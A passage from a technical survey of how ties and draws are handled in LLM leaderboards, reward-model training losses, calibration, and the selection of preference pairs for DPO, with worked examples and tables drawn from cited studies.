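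Dropping draws also makes rankings less precise. If 35% of votes are draws and they are as informative as the rest, leaving them out widens a leaderboard's confidence intervals by about 24%. The loss of precision may be worst for closely matched models, which take the most votes to separate and, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, also draw more often.

Letting the probability of a draw depend on the prompt might work better. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) predicts each model's strength and a tie coefficient from the prompt, then uses them in a Rao-Kupper model. An easy factual question can have a high tie coefficient, so a draw on it is expected and barely affects the estimated strengths. A draw on a prompt that usually produces a winner is better evidence that the models are equally good at that kind of task. However, this method has to learn much more from the same votes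 than a model with one strength per competitor.

### How arenas count "tie" and "both are bad"

Tang and colleagues combine the "tie" and "both are bad" votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) into a single category of draws. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that 18.7% of the votes in its sample were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Combining them could therefore hide a link between draws and prompt difficulty, if easy prompts produce ties and hard ones produce pairs of bad answers.

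The same study interprets a vote of "both are bad" as a sign that neither answer met the voter's standard. The share of these votes rose over time. Changes in prompts, models and the website explain part of the rise, and the study attributes the rest to voters becoming more demanding. If a leaderboard counts each of these votes as half a win for each model, stricter voters will move the ratings closer together even when the models haven't changed.

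Leaderboards and datasets handle the two kinds of vote in different ways:

- **Dropping ties.** MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings* leaves ties out of both its win rates and its counts of battles.
- **Half a win.** *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, gives each model half a win for a tie. It also records a tie when the AI judge's output is unreadable twice in a row. If that happened on 5% of prompts, a model that won 80% of the others would score 78.5%.
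- **Half a win for a tie, nothing for "both are bad".** Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* scores a tie as 0.5 but gives "both are bad" a 0, the same as a loss. Anyone who uses only these scores can't tell whether the other model's answer was better or also bad.
- **A separate probability for each.** *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* adds an imaginary "bad" model with a strength coefficient of zero. The lower the coefficients of the two real models, the more likely a vote of "both are bad" becomes.

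Only the last of these uses a "both are bad" vote as evidence of low quality without counting it as a win for the other side.

Arena still uses Bradley-Terry. The company, then called LMArena, released its ranking code with that model and an extension that adjusts for style, such as formatting. Chiang and colleagues note that their method can accept any vote between 0 and 1, so a tie could be scored as 0.5. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, explains how Arena chooses and weights battles but not how it scores the two kinds of draw.

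According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began turning 10% of ordinary chats into battles in March 2026 and has counted the votes since May. It discards a battle if the user skips the vote, so these votes include no draws. They favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added terms to its Bradley-Terry model to correct for both biases.

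A draw can also affect the next vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that users can continue a conversation with two new models after voting. If the last vote had a winner, both new models receive the winning answer in the conversation. After a tie or "both are bad", each receives a different answer, so the next comparison is less fair. About 30% of votes came from continued conversations.

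Arena also calls models "tied" when their scores are too close to separate. It gives each model a unique rank, along with a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank that its confidence interval allows. Suppose three models have confidence intervals of 1500–1520, 1490–1508 and 1450–1470. The first two could each be first or second, so they are tied, while the third is clearly third. This kind of tie can occur even if voters never choose a draw, and more votes can break it.

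Leaderboard designers could fit the ranking once with draws and once without, and publish each model's rate of both kinds of draw. If two models swap places between the fits, readers should know that the models' order depends on whether draws are counted.

### How a common opponent creates draws

Comparing every pair of models takes a large number of judgments, so many benchmarks compare each model with one common opponent, the anchor. This can create draws even if the judge never calls one. If models A and B both beat the anchor on a prompt, those results don't help rank them against each other.

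A mid-ranked anchor wastes the fewest comparisons. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models by comparing each with the anchor, and the judge always picks the stronger of the two. An anchor with ten models above it and ten below separates 100 of the 190 pairs of models. If only two models are better than the anchor, it separates 36 pairs, and if none are, it separates none.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested this with 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. They had five AI judges compare every pair of models on every prompt, a total of 173,250 comparisons per judge, and checked how well each model would have worked as the anchor. They counted a prompt as informative for two models if the judge gave them different verdicts against the anchor, even if one was a slight win and the other a clear win.

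With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 Mini was the anchor with the highest share of informative results, at 61%. The share was only 45% for o3, the strongest model in the group, which beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Rankings using o3 as the anchor also agreed least with the full set of comparisons.

Uninformative results increase the number of prompts a benchmark needs. The table shows how many it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

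| Better model's share of informative results | Informative results needed | Prompts needed at 61% | Prompts needed at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Even with the best anchor, 750 prompts are too few to detect a 55–45 difference reliably. For an average anchor, taking the strength of each verdict into account reduced the number of prompts needed to detect that difference from 1,143 to 930.

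The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, switching from the worst anchor to the best raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31. When the judges compared every pair, the best judge's correlation was 0.18 higher than the worst one's but still only 0.51, so a good anchor can't make up for a judge whose preferences differ from people's.

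Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an anchor where possible. Comparing three models with each other takes no more judgments than comparing each with an anchor, and a developer who only wants to know whether a new method beats an old one can compare the two directly. For a full leaderboard, they suggest choosing a mid-ranked model as the anchor, testing it on a small sample and publishing the share of informative results. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors. The test needs repeating as stronger models join the leaderboard, because a mid-ranked anchor will eventually lose to nearly all of them.

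## Fitting a reward model to ties and degrees of preference

A leaderboard estimates only one strength per model, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. Developers of reward models face the same choice about ties and can turn the same three-outcome models into a training loss.

### What forced ties do to the margin

Suppose raters behave as the Rao-Kupper model describes, but the form has no tie option and they settle each tie at random. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* worked out in 2024 what an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model then learns. With unlimited data, its predicted win rate for A equals A's true wins plus half the ties. If d is the true margin and θ the tie parameter, the learned margin is

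d + log( (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) )

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the margin shrinks. With θ at 5, a value at which two equal answers tie two-thirds of the time, the effect is as follows:

| True margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 3.08 |

A margin shrinks by at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.96 here, so wide margins lose a much smaller share of their size than narrow ones, which lose nearly half. The order of the answers stays the same, so random choices do little harm beyond adding noise if a developer only wants to know which answer is better. They matter more when the size of the margin affects training.

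The margins shrink less if raters' guesses are better than chance, as they were for dots and web pages. If raters share a habit, such as favoring longer responses, the order can change too.

The study's main weakness is that it had no human-labeled ties. Instead, two AI judges labeled ties in a dataset of over 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 70B found 847 (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 72B found 3,553 (about 2%), far below the tie rates in human votes. The study also tried correcting for the shrinkage in the original data, which had no ties. This raised a tiny model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%. The shrinkage never changes which answer scores higher, so removing it can't easily explain the gain. The correction may instead have changed how quickly the barely trained model learned.

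### Losses that accept a tie

The simplest way to train on a tie is to give it a soft label of 0.5. For a reward margin d of A over B, the loss is then −0.5 log σ(d) − 0.5 log σ(−d), which is lowest when d is 0. The alternative is a three-outcome loss, the negative logarithm of the Rao-Kupper probability of the outcome the rater recorded. For a tie, the slope of this loss with respect to d is P(A wins) − P(B wins), so training pulls the margin toward zero more strongly when the model favors A more strongly.

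The table shows the slopes for both kinds of loss, with θ = 5. Training narrows A's lead where the slope is positive and widens it where the slope is negative.

| A's current lead | Tie, soft label | Tie, three-outcome | A wins, Bradley-Terry | A wins, three-outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.83 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.91 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

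For narrow margins, the two methods treat ties almost identically. They differ more on wins, which the three-outcome loss pushes much further apart.

The best test on human labels comes from video generation. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 182,000 comparisons of AI-generated videos. Professional annotators chose A, B or a tie for visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched its prompt. They then trained the same small model with the Bradley-Terry loss and with the three-outcome loss, again with θ at 5. The Bradley-Terry model gave many tied pairs large margins, while the three-outcome model gave most of them margins near zero.

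| Accuracy | Random scores | Bradley-Terry | Three-outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality, with ties | 47.4% | 52.3% | 60.5% |
| Visual quality, without ties | 49.9% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion quality, with ties | 59.1% | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Motion quality, without ties | 49.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match to prompt, with ties | 37.3% | 53.1% | 53.6% |
| Match to prompt, without ties | 50.4% | 71.6% | 72.1% |

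The figures with ties are acc_eq after tie calibration, so the Bradley-Terry model was also scored at its best threshold. Random scores reach 59% on motion quality because the calibration can call every pair a tie. Compared with that baseline, the Bradley-Terry model had learned almost nothing about which pairs were tied on motion. The three-outcome loss helped most on the two aspects with many ties, but it lowered accuracy on pairs with a winner by about one percentage point. It made little difference to prompt matching, where ties were least common.

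Some developers infer ties from labels on single outputs. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, had annotators mark each video as a pass or a fail, then treated any two passes as tied, with a soft label of 0.5. They did not treat two failures as tied, because one failed video may be far more deformed than the other. (Liu and colleagues could use ties between bad videos because their annotators had compared the two directly.)

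Adding the ties raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%, but made more difference to the video generator trained with that model. The generator's score for how realistic people looked rose from 0.843 to 0.869 with the ordinary reward model, and to 0.900 with the one trained on ties. Lian and colleagues explain that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't limit how differently a model scores two good videos. If a superficial feature earns one of them an unusually high score, the generator learns to produce that feature.

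Their explanation is incomplete. Their training method computes each video's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the video's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four good videos score 2, 2, 2 and 6, the last has an advantage of 1.7. If a better reward model scores them 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the advantage is still 1.7. Pulling good scores together therefore helps mainly in groups that also contain bad videos.

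*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) avoids this by leaving out the division. It compares a model's arguments in small tournaments that allow ties, then uses each argument's Rao-Kupper strength as its reward. It also pulls all strengths toward a neutral value, because an argument that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite strength.

How ties are handled doesn't always matter much. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict how simple environments change, using comparisons between pairs of predictions. When two predictions were equally accurate, it either dropped the pair or labeled it 0.5. In the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties cut a baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of RENEW's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Both differences were within the uncertainty of the five training runs.

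The three-outcome loss is still in use. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, used it with the tie parameter set to 5 for a new video reward model. Annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 on visual quality, motion and prompt matching, and the last two counted double. Two videos tied if their weighted totals differed by 1 or less, so a one-point lead in visual quality alone was a tie, but the same lead in motion alone was a win.

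Cheng and colleagues' model reached 72.2% accuracy with ties, compared with 61.3% for the model from Liu and colleagues. However, it was much larger and had different training data, and Cheng and colleagues did not test it without the tie loss. The overall training formula in their paper doesn't include a term for ties. The result is good evidence for the whole system but little evidence about the effect of the tie loss.

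### Margins for stronger preferences

When a rater picks a winner, the three-outcome loss is the same as Bradley-Terry with log θ subtracted from the winner's lead. A developer can also subtract an amount that depends on how strongly the rater preferred the winner. Meta did this for its Llama 2 models in 2023, with the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In one version, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 when the rater saw a negligible difference or was unsure. If two answers have equal scores, raising the margin from 0 to 1 changes the slope of the loss from −0.5 to −0.73, so training moves the scores further apart when the preference is strong.

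A newer approach has the reward model predict a range of possible scores. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* (2026), a language model reads an answer, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 become a distribution over scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer's score is higher than the rejected one's. A shorter scale shows how this works:

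| Score | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The chosen answer scores higher if it gets a 2 and the other a 1 (0.3 × 0.2), or if it gets a 3 and the other a 1 or 2 (0.6 × 0.7), for a total probability of 0.48. The rejected answer scores higher with probability 0.17, and the two score equally with probability 0.35. The loss treats equal scores as a failure because every training pair has a winner, but a developer could train on ties by maximizing the probability of equal scores instead.

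The same study adds optional labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which training ties to scores of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. This limits the gap between two good answers to about two points, even if raters consistently prefer one of them. The researchers compared the methods on 500 role-playing questions with 5 to 10 answers each. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better of two answers:

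| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Ordinal scores | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Ordinal scores with quality labels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

Each refinement adds a point or two over plain Bradley-Terry. With the larger dataset, a simple margin beat ordinal scores used without quality labels. On general benchmarks, replacing the ordinal loss with Bradley-Terry in the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered results by 1.1–2.1%. The quality labels helped on some of those benchmarks and hurt on others. The researchers attribute the mixed results to noise in the labels, which came mostly from AI.

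How a developer turns the distribution into one score matters much more. Taking the average worked well, but using only the most likely digit lowered results by 8.7–17.5%, mainly because it created many ties.

Reward Lightning does the opposite of Llama 2 and caps the margins of easy pairs. Its training data included 12,000 pairs of one real and one generated video, which a model can tell apart by superficial signs. Cheng and colleagues kept a running average of the margins on harder pairs. An easy pair stopped influencing training once its margin exceeded that average. Accuracy was 72.2% with this cap and 62.2% without it.

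Both methods can be right. If a rater strongly prefers one of two similar outputs, the strength of that preference is probably informative about quality. But if a pair is easy to judge only because one video is real footage, the model won't learn much from it about what makes a generated video good.

### Can a reward margin be read as a confidence?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(margin) is the probability that the higher-scored answer is preferred, so a margin of 2 should mean an 88% chance. This is accurate only if people's choices follow the model, the training data were ample, the loss was unmodified and the new answers are similar to those in the training data.

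Overtraining is a common cause of poor calibration. Most pairs have only one label, and a large model can learn to reproduce nearly all of these labels. The loss then keeps falling as the margins grow, so further training makes the model more confident even if it has learned nothing new.

Margin losses distort the predicted preference probabilities by design. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, and every rater calls their choice significantly better. Plain Bradley-Terry would learn a reward difference of 1.39, which correctly translates to an 80% preference for A. With a margin m of 1 in the loss, the learned difference is 2.15, which translates to 90%.

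For a model trained with the three-outcome loss, σ(margin) gives the wrong win probability, whether or not ties are counted. With θ at 5 and a margin of 2, σ(margin) is 88%, but the model predicts that A wins about 60% of comparisons and ties 38%. If ties are left out, A wins 96%.

The raw scores are even less meaningful than the margins. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt leaves the margins within that prompt unchanged, so the usual training can't establish whether a 3 on one prompt is as good as a 3 on another. Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by also pairing videos from different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effect on the model trained with it.

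A developer can check calibration with a reliability table. The first step is to collect human verdicts on pairs that the reward model hasn't seen. The developer then groups the pairs by margin and compares the predicted win rate in each group with the share of verdicts that favored the higher-scoring answer. This made-up example has 1,000 pairs:

| Average margin | Pairs | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate | Prediction after halving margins |
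|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 300 | 82% | 67% | 68% |
| 3 | 200 | 95% | 83% | 82% |
| 5 | 100 | 99% | 91% | 92% |

The model is overconfident at every level, with an average error of 9.7 percentage points. Temperature scaling fixes this by dividing every margin by a single number T, so the prediction becomes σ(margin / T). The developer picks the T that gives the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on one set of labeled pairs and checks it on another. Here, T = 2 reduces the average error to 1 percentage point.

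Temperature scaling never changes which answer scores higher, and it can't correct errors that differ between kinds of pairs. If a model is overconfident about essays and underconfident about code, one temperature can't fix both.

The results in the table depend on how ties are counted. Suppose a group of 100 pairs has 42 wins for the higher-scoring answer, 28 losses and 30 ties. The win rate is 60% without the ties and 57% if each counts as half a win, so a model that predicted 60% is perfectly calibrated under the first rule and slightly overconfident under the second. The table should include the rule used, or a separate column for ties if the model predicts them.

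Published results suggest that margins need this check. Zhang and colleagues found that Skywork's margins implied a clear favorite even on pairs that most raters had called ties. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* reports better calibration for its own models. Calibration error fell from 26.7 points in the untrained 32-billion-parameter model to 10.6 after ordinal training and 5.2 with quality labels. But this test measured whether the model put each answer in the right quality group, which the quality labels had trained it to do, and not whether the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other.

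A larger margin also doesn't always mean a better reward model. Lian and colleagues added a second loss that trained each score to predict a pass or a fail. Accuracy hardly changed (78.5% to 78.3%), but the average margin fell from 3.72 to 2.97 and the video generator improved less. They attribute the smaller improvement to the smaller margin, but their training method divides by the standard deviation, so shrinking all the scores equally would have had no effect. A likelier cause, which they also mention, is that the second loss bunched the scores into two clusters and erased differences within each.

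### Several right answers: the Ties test in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests how reward models score equally good answers, which binary-choice benchmarks leave out. In its Ties subset, each prompt has several correct answers as well as incorrect ones. The score for this subset combines two tests:

1. Does every correct answer score higher than every incorrect one?
2. Is the gap between correct and incorrect answers larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers?

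Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number below 10", and the gap in the second test runs from the lowest correct score to the highest incorrect one. Three imaginary reward models might score the answers like this:

| Reward model | Scores for 2, 3, 5 and 7 | Scores for 4 and 9 | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.2, 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 | 0.2, 0.5 | Pass | Pass (2.4 against 0.3) |
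| Q | 5.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 0.2, 1.0 | Pass | Fail (0.5 against 3.5) |
| R | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 1.0 | Fail | Fail |

Model Q never scores a wrong answer above a correct one, but it would still be a poor reward model for training. A policy would gain only 0.5 by changing "9" to "7" and another 3.5 by changing "7" to "2", so it would learn to answer "2" every time. *RewardBench 2* gives this as the reason for the second test, since the reward for becoming correct should be larger than the reward for giving less varied correct answers.

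The Ties subset has only 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, but it makes up a sixth of the final score, which is a plain average of six subset scores. Each Ties prompt therefore counts almost five times as much as a prompt in the largest subset, which has 495.

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) shows that scores on the Ties subset can change substantially without retraining. The open model Qwen3-32B scored 56.9% on Ties with an ordinary prompt and 82.4% when also given a list of explicit grading criteria. No other subset improved by more than about 10 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to the criteria helping the model judge ambiguous cases decisively. That explanation is odd for this subset, because a good model should have almost no preference among right answers while decisively rejecting wrong ones.

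The two percentages correspond to exactly 58 and 84 prompts out of 102. The study therefore seems to have counted the prompts the model got right instead of using the official combined score, so its figures may not be comparable with leaderboard scores. Its overall result, a rise from 75.6% to 82.3%, also gives each prompt equal weight. Giving each of the six subsets equal weight instead, the rise is from 70.9% to 79.4%.

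Many evaluations of AI judges don't test how they handle ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) both leave out the Ties subset because it doesn't fit their method of picking one best answer. The second study also counts a judge as wrong whenever two answers share the top score.

Similarly, *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for scoring research ideas, treats a lower tie rate as better. Judges that gave whole-number ratings often tied more than 40–60% of pairs, while the study's own reward models gave exactly equal scores to about 1% or fewer. Finer scores are useful if they reflect real differences, but adding random noise to whole-number ratings would also bring the tie rate close to zero. A low tie rate is therefore a good sign only if the judge also does well on a test like Ties, which noise would make harder to pass.

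### Reward models that report uncertainty

A margin near zero can mean that two answers are equally good or that the reward model can't determine which is better. One way to distinguish these cases is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and check whether their margins agree.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* gives examples from ten reward models that another team had trained on the same data. In one, a user wanted help planning a running routine, and both replies were short questions about what the user had in mind. The average margin between the replies' scores was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models. The models consistently gave the replies similar scores, which seems right.

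Agreement can also be misleading. Two replies about the themes of *Oliver Twist* had an average margin of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Many readers would still see a clear winner, since one reply listed several themes and the other drifted into general remarks about raising children.

A single reward model can express uncertainty by predicting a distribution of scores for each answer. Suppose two answers both average 5 on the nine-point scale. If the model puts all its probability on 5 for both, it predicts a tie. If it gives each answer a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 9, either answer could be much better than the other. The averages alone don't distinguish these two cases.

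*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* argues that such a two-peaked distribution can also represent disagreement between raters. The distribution alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Developers can use uncertainty as a penalty when training a policy. With an ensemble, they can take the lowest score that any member gives, or subtract some multiple of the variance from the average. This example has four reward models and subtracts the variance once:

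| Answer | Four scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Odd answer that two models overrate | 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 2.25 | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| Padded answer that all four overrate | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Both penalties stop the odd answer from beating the sound one, but neither helps with the padded answer. If raters usually broke ties by choosing the longer answer, every model trained on their labels will tend to score longer answers higher, and the ensemble will agree on a score that is too high.

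Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that these two penalties made policies less likely to exploit errors in the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues also found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles helped, particularly when the members came from separate pretraining runs and not just separate fine-tuning runs, but policies still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared.

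Before using such a penalty, a developer should make the ensemble members' scores comparable. Each model's scores for a prompt can include an arbitrary constant, so two models that agree on every margin between answers may appear to disagree widely. Subtracting each model's score for the same reference answer removes the constant. The variance doesn't reveal errors that all the members share, so people also need to check some of the answers that the whole ensemble scores highly.

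## Choosing which doubtful pairs to train on

A developer can also deal with doubtful comparisons before training, by keeping the usual loss and changing which pairs go into it. There are five main choices:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every pair | Errors are few and random | Shared habits of the raters stay in the data |
| Drop pairs with small margins | Most of them are really ties | Subtle but real differences disappear |
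| Drop pairs the model finds hard | They are wrong or beyond the model | The model trains only on easy distinctions |
| Flip suspicious labels | Most of them are reversed | Correct labels become wrong ones |
| Buy more labels for close pairs | Another rater could settle them | Some pairs have no winner to find |

Dropping close pairs is still common. The developers of LLM-jp-4 had an AI judge score several answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, then paired the best answer with the worst (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). For most data, they kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst.

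### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Random label errors, like random choices between tied answers, shrink a reward model's margins but usually don't change the order of the answers. If 90% of raters prefer A to B and a software fault reverses 20% of labels, 74% of the records still favor A, but the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chat replies, and trained models on them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average margin of a small DeBERTa model, while it took 33% to do the same to the larger Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy didn't track the margin, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss the damage. Swapping half of the labels removes all their information about quality, but the model's scores still rose with answer length.

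Real labelling errors are less random than simulated ones. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) for each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even after training on the label. When GPT-4 judged held-out pairs, its choices matched the human label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54% of those with margins near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest.

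They also split the training data into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The lowest two tenths produced models that did worse than guessing, and the next two produced models right about half the time. The other six worked well, although the tenth with the widest margins was not the best. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful for training.

This doesn't prove that all of those labels were mistakes. A model trained only on exceptions to the common pattern will learn the reverse of that pattern, even if the exceptions are the honest preferences of a minority.

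### Keeping the widest margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, compared wide, near-zero and negative margins directly. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time, and measured margins in two ways. The external margin came from a separate reward model. The implicit margin came from a small DPO model, using the reward that DPO derives from a policy's probabilities. The table shows win rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

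| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Widest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Widest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
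| Both kinds of margin combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with margins near zero gave worse results than training on random pairs in all six comparisons. On the summaries, training on the pairs with the widest implicit margins also gave much worse results than training on random pairs. Random pairs gave better results than the full dataset on two of the three tasks, so part of the apparent benefit of filtering on those tasks came from training on less data. A fair test should therefore compare a filtered subset with a random subset of the same size.

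The combined method converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, then combines the probabilities:

p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.69, while a pair with 0.7 and 0.7 gets 0.84. The method therefore favors pairs on which both sources moderately support the label over pairs on which they conflict.

The exact cutoff may matter less. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) raised the minimum rating gap between two answers from 1 to 5, and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o changed by at most 2.4 points. They ran each setting once and did not test a gap below 1, so the result provides little evidence about whether to filter at all.

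### Dropping the pairs a model finds hard

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) call a pair hard if a model that hasn't trained on it does badly on it. They split the data in half, train a DPO model on each half and measure its loss on the other half. They do this for three different splits, average the losses for each pair and train the final model on the pairs with the lowest average loss.

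On UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, Gao and colleagues kept the easiest 50% of pairs. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the figures for ordinary DPO came from another paper and the team chose the 50% cutoff after seeing results on the same questions, though with a different judge.

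They argue that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not necessarily errors. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, training on those pairs still did damage. This is good evidence that most of the labels were not simply reversed, but it doesn't rule out ties, because neither label is right when two answers are equal.

Their better evidence is that larger models could use more of the hard pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did best when 64% of the data was kept, and a 14-billion-parameter model did best with 81%. But larger models may also tolerate wrong labels better, as Gemma did in *Aligning to Illusions*, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of labeling errors either.

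### Keeping the hard pairs instead

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They use a model that has already been through preference training to calculate implicit margins, then keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO:

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Lowest margins, 10% | Gao and colleagues' method, 10% |
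|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

The advantage over random pairs is consistent but only about one point. The comparison with Gao and colleagues' method is hard to interpret because that method normally keeps at least half of the data. They warn that keeping too little leaves only the simplest pairs.

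Qi and colleagues argue that, among pairs the model ranks correctly, those with margins near zero change it most. But a bigger change isn't necessarily an improvement. Mislabeled pairs with large negative margins change the model even more, and Qi and colleagues' method puts such pairs first because it uses the signed margin.

### Why the advice conflicts

A margin near zero can mean that the two answers are equally good. But the rater may also have clicked on the wrong answer, or one answer may contain an error, such as a wrong sign in its twelfth line, that a careful rater noticed and the scoring model missed. Dropping the pair is sensible if the answers are equal, but if the model missed an error, it removes an example the model needs to learn to detect such errors.

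A better formula can't fully separate these cases if each pair has only one label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures agreement between a model and a label as tanh(d/2), where d is the margin, and makes it negative if they disagree. For a margin of 4, agreement is 0.96 or −0.96, so a wrong label stands out. For a margin of 0.1, it is 0.05 or −0.05, so a wrong label looks almost the same as a right one.

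The studies also measure different things. At the start of DPO training, the policy is identical to its reference model, so every implicit margin is zero and the developer has to get margins from somewhere else:

| Study | Source of the margin | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | A reward model, and a small model trained on 2,000 of the pairs | Widest margins |
| Gao and colleagues | Models trained on the other half of the data | Lowest loss |
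| Qi and colleagues | A model that had finished preference training | Lowest margins |

Deng and colleagues found that external and implicit margins were only weakly correlated, while implicit margins from two sizes of Llama agreed closely. This may explain why negative implicit margins were so harmful in their tests but apparently useful in Qi and colleagues' tests. A model trained on part of a dataset learns its main pattern, so a negative margin marks an exception, whereas a model trained elsewhere may give a negative margin because the dataset contains something it hasn't learned. The studies also used different models and amounts of data, and none of them tested this explanation.

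Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two kinds of advice. They look for pairs that a reward model separates widely and the policy does not:

score = |external margin| − |implicit margin|

The implicit margin is computed from the policy's average log-probability per token, which needs no reference model. Training on the top 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the two models tested.

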